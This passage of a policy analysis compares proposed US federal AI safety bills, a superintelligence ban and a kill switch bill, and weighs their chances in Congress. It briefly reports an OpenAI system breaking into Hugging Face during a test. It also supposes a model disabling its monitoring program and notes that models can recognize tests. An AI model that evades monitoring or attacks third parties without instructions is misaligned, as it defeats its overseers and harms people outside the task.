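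Deception would count only if it occurred outside a designed evaluation and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations makes sense because researchers often try to provoke deception to study it. But OpenAI's system was taking a test when it broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could have argued that the deception clause did not apply. The clause on loss of control almost certainly would have applied.

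The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a company was using only internally.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would have private verification organizations check models, but it would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

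Requiring approval before release matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release its model unless the government steps in, so an overworked office would let some models through with little scrutiny. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval. This would give AI companies a strong interest in a well-funded regulator, but it would also delay safe models that people could benefit from.

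Schiff (2026) had given his reasons that September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and failed. He considered independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law requiring them at every company. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to accept such evaluators by then, but their promises did not bind other companies.

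### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use matters because a company can use a new model for AI research months before the public hears of it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

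Rep. Sara Jacobs said companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI could not have argued in its defense that nobody told the system to attack. A different House Democrat had proposed a separate draft in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

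The draft is also the first of these bills to directly address the speed of AI development. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into developing a model. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

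This is close to the speed limit Amodei asked for, and it would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed unit for measuring capability. Inspectors can count chips more easily, but a company that finds a better training method can make a much stronger model with the same number of chips.

The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in April 2027, those measures would take effect in October 2028, at least a year after the latest date Amodei gave for a dangerous swarm of AI agents.

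Hashim and colleagues' comparison, together with the sponsors' statements, gives this picture:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main check before release | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against federal safety standards |
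| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of AI development | None | None | CAISI may set them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in November by the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

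Supporters and critics of the ban disagree mainly about the list of precursors. Supporters think a ban that starts only when superintelligence exists would come too late, because by then it might be impossible to switch the system off. A useful ban therefore has to cover weaker systems. But a ban that starts earlier also covers more ordinary software and risks more of the benefits Obama mentioned, such as faster drug development.

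In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could leave existing chatbots and medical research tools alone. Congress would still have to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code for the next model. It would have to decide how much of the work people must do, or which decisions they must make themselves.

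Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would make that decision. It could adjust the rule as the technology changed, but an administration that wanted faster progress could set a very loose limit or none. If Congress wrote Casar's ban into law, no agency could relax it, and Congress would have to vote again to correct a bad definition.

### One new model under each bill

To see how the rules differ, suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue trains a frontier model after they have all taken effect. The company uses the model internally for two months, mostly to write code and run experiments for its successor. In the fifth week, the model disables a program that was monitoring it. At the end of the two months, the company wants to sell access to the public.

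Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would already have a safety plan, and a licensed verifier would check whether the company was following it. No official would have to approve the two months of internal use. If the revised bill keeps the July rules on incidents and the fifth-week episode amounted to a critical safety incident, the company would have to report it within 72 hours. The commerce secretary could then suspend the model. If the secretary did nothing, the company could fix the problem, publish a model card and release the model.

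The MONITOR Act would require the company to get permission before releasing the model. A verifier would examine the model, and the episode in week five would presumably count against it. But a rule on releases would not by itself have stopped the company from using the model for five weeks, and OpenAI's system also did its damage before release.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, because government evaluators would test the model before the company used it to work on the successor. They might discover its tendency to disable monitoring before it had access to anything important. They might also miss that tendency, because models can recognize tests, as Coxon pointed out. CAISI could require people to approve the model's experiments or limit how much more capable the successor may be. If the model later attacked a customer's supplier without instructions, the supplier could seek damages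 from the company.

The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development, so the company could not train the model. Under the narrower ban Casar wants, the company could train and sell the model but might have to avoid using it to develop its successor.

Emergency orders work only if the company can stop its model. In July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress could combine this bill with any of the three safety bills,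 but it would need to decide whether Commerce or Homeland Security gives the order.

### Separate bills for children and jobs

The three main bills address safety, mostly the risk of catastrophe. They do not address Obama's other two subjects, children and jobs. A chatbot could pass a test for bioweapons knowledge and still harm a lonely 13-year-old by encouraging the child to rely on it for company.

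Schiff has a separate bill for that problem, the SAFE KIDS Act, which he introduced in June with John Curtis, a Utah Republican. It would require AI chatbots to have design guardrails and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Curtis wanted to protect children from harmful content, unhealthy emotional dependence and misuse of their personal information, according to his office (Office of Sen. John Curtis, 2026). The bill is milder than Randi Weingarten's proposed ban on companion chatbots for under-16s, and its effectiveness depends partly on parents knowing the settings exist.

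Democrats have less to offer on jobs. The Great American AI Act had provisions on AI education and the workforce, but the FRONTIER Act kept only the part on frontier models. Mark Kelly's worker fund and the taxes that Elizabeth Warren and Casar proposed would raise money for people who lose work, but they would not show the government where the losses are happening, the question Obama thought Democrats should start with.

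The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs caused by AI. Companies might disagree about which layoffs AI caused, and some would have an incentive to blame something else. But even imperfect reports would help Congress decide whether to spend money helping junior office workers or truck drivers.

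### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Trump's objection to slowing AI applies much more to some of the three safety bills than to others. An audit or a model card takes a company some time and money, but probably not enough to lose a race with China. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow could matter a great deal, since Chinese companies would not have to follow it.

Obernolte said the July FRONTIER Act would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI," a goal the bill could not guarantee. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could better answer concerns about US leadership because their bill would let CAISI set a pace limit without requiring it to. Officials could wait for an agreement with China or tighten the limit only when American models became dangerous, though this argument would persuade only people who trust those officials.

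Smaller developers worry about the cost of complying. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said it covered "only ... the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. The June draft had also limited its coverage, exempting developers with $50 million or less in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

A revenue test protects small businesses, but it could also exempt a laboratory that has a powerful model and billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell. Congress should avoid this problem as California and New York did, by using revenue only to decide which frontier developers are "large" and have extra duties.

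Critics also fear that these bills would concentrate power in the biggest AI companies or in the government. The MONITOR Act poses the greatest risk of entrenching big companies, since established firms can usually get a license more easily than newcomers. All three bills risk giving the government too much power. A commerce secretary who can block a model could punish a company that criticized the president or protect one that supported the president.

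The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, and Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" at a "serious and immediate danger." Trahan's office called the Under Secretary's rulemaking power under the July bill narrow, and the public could comment on proposed rules first. But the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote. The secretary is currently Howard Lutnick, so Democrats would be giving a great deal of power over AI to an official whose judgment on AI chips they do not trust. They plan to investigate his department over its dealings with Nvidia.

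Stronger state laws would offer some protection if the federal regulator did a poor job. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. States could not stop a secretary from blocking a model for political reasons, but they could act if the secretary ignored a dangerous one. But companies would have to follow several sets of rules, which was the problem Trump and Obernolte wanted to solve.

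### The votes needed

With 260 seats, House Democrats will be able to pass an AI bill without Republicans, even if they lose more than 40 of their own votes. It is less clear when the bill will get a vote, because health care comes first. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. From January, Republican leaders will no longer be able to keep such bills off the floor.

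Democrats and their allies are expected to have 54 votes in the Senate, so they would need six Republicans to end a filibuster, and more if any Democrats objected.

Hawley is probably the Republican most likely to support strong rules. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test the most powerful systems, and a developer that released one without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. The department would then use the test results to recommend standards, certification and licensing to Congress, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan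 moment on Capitol Hill*.

Curtis has worked with Schiff on child safety, and Ted Cruz has talked about legislation on catastrophic risks. Neither has endorsed any of the three main bills. Even if both joined Hawley, Democrats would be three votes short.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead the committee and could influence which version moves forward. In October she published six principles for a law on catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that her plan included a federal role in testing. That brings her closer to the SAFE AI Act than to bills that leave testing to private organizations.

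Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member present. On the same seat counts, Democrats would need 30 House Republicans, about one in six, and 13 Senate Republicans, more than one in four. Only one House Republican, Maloy, has sponsored or cosponsored any of the three bills.

### Whether Trump would sign a bill

The main reason to think Trump might sign a bill is what his administration has done since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bullock writes that officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and that the change after Mythos was remarkable. Trump later signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

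Republicans also have an electoral reason to act. Moran, the co-sponsor of the kill switch bill, argued in an opinion piece for Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

But Trump was still attacking attempts to limit AI in September, and an informal approval process lets his officials decide case by case without limits from Congress. He has also consistently wanted federal law to override state rules, which none of the three bills would do. He is more likely to sign something like the July FRONTIER Act, which had Republican sponsors and replaced some state powers with national requirements for audits and incident reports.

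Democrats would then have to decide how much state power over AI to give up for a federal law they could get in 2027. Preemption that comes with federal safety rules should be judged differently from the moratorium on state AI laws that senators rejected in 2025, which offered no such rules.

A narrow trade would be easier to defend than the three-year override that Democrats rejected in June. States would give up rules on audits and incident reports but keep their powers over child safety, hiring and data centers.

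Democrats could also send Trump a stronger bill, let him veto it and campaign on the veto in 2028. Trahan argued in the same Transformer series that they can't wait until then to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for. A veto would give the next Democratic candidate a clear plan to run on, but AI companies would go at least two more years without a federal safety law.

Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Republicans badly want to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to repeal a law that shields online platforms from lawsuits. Both chambers overrode the veto within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. It was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term. The next defense bill that Democrats control will probably not reach him until late 2027.
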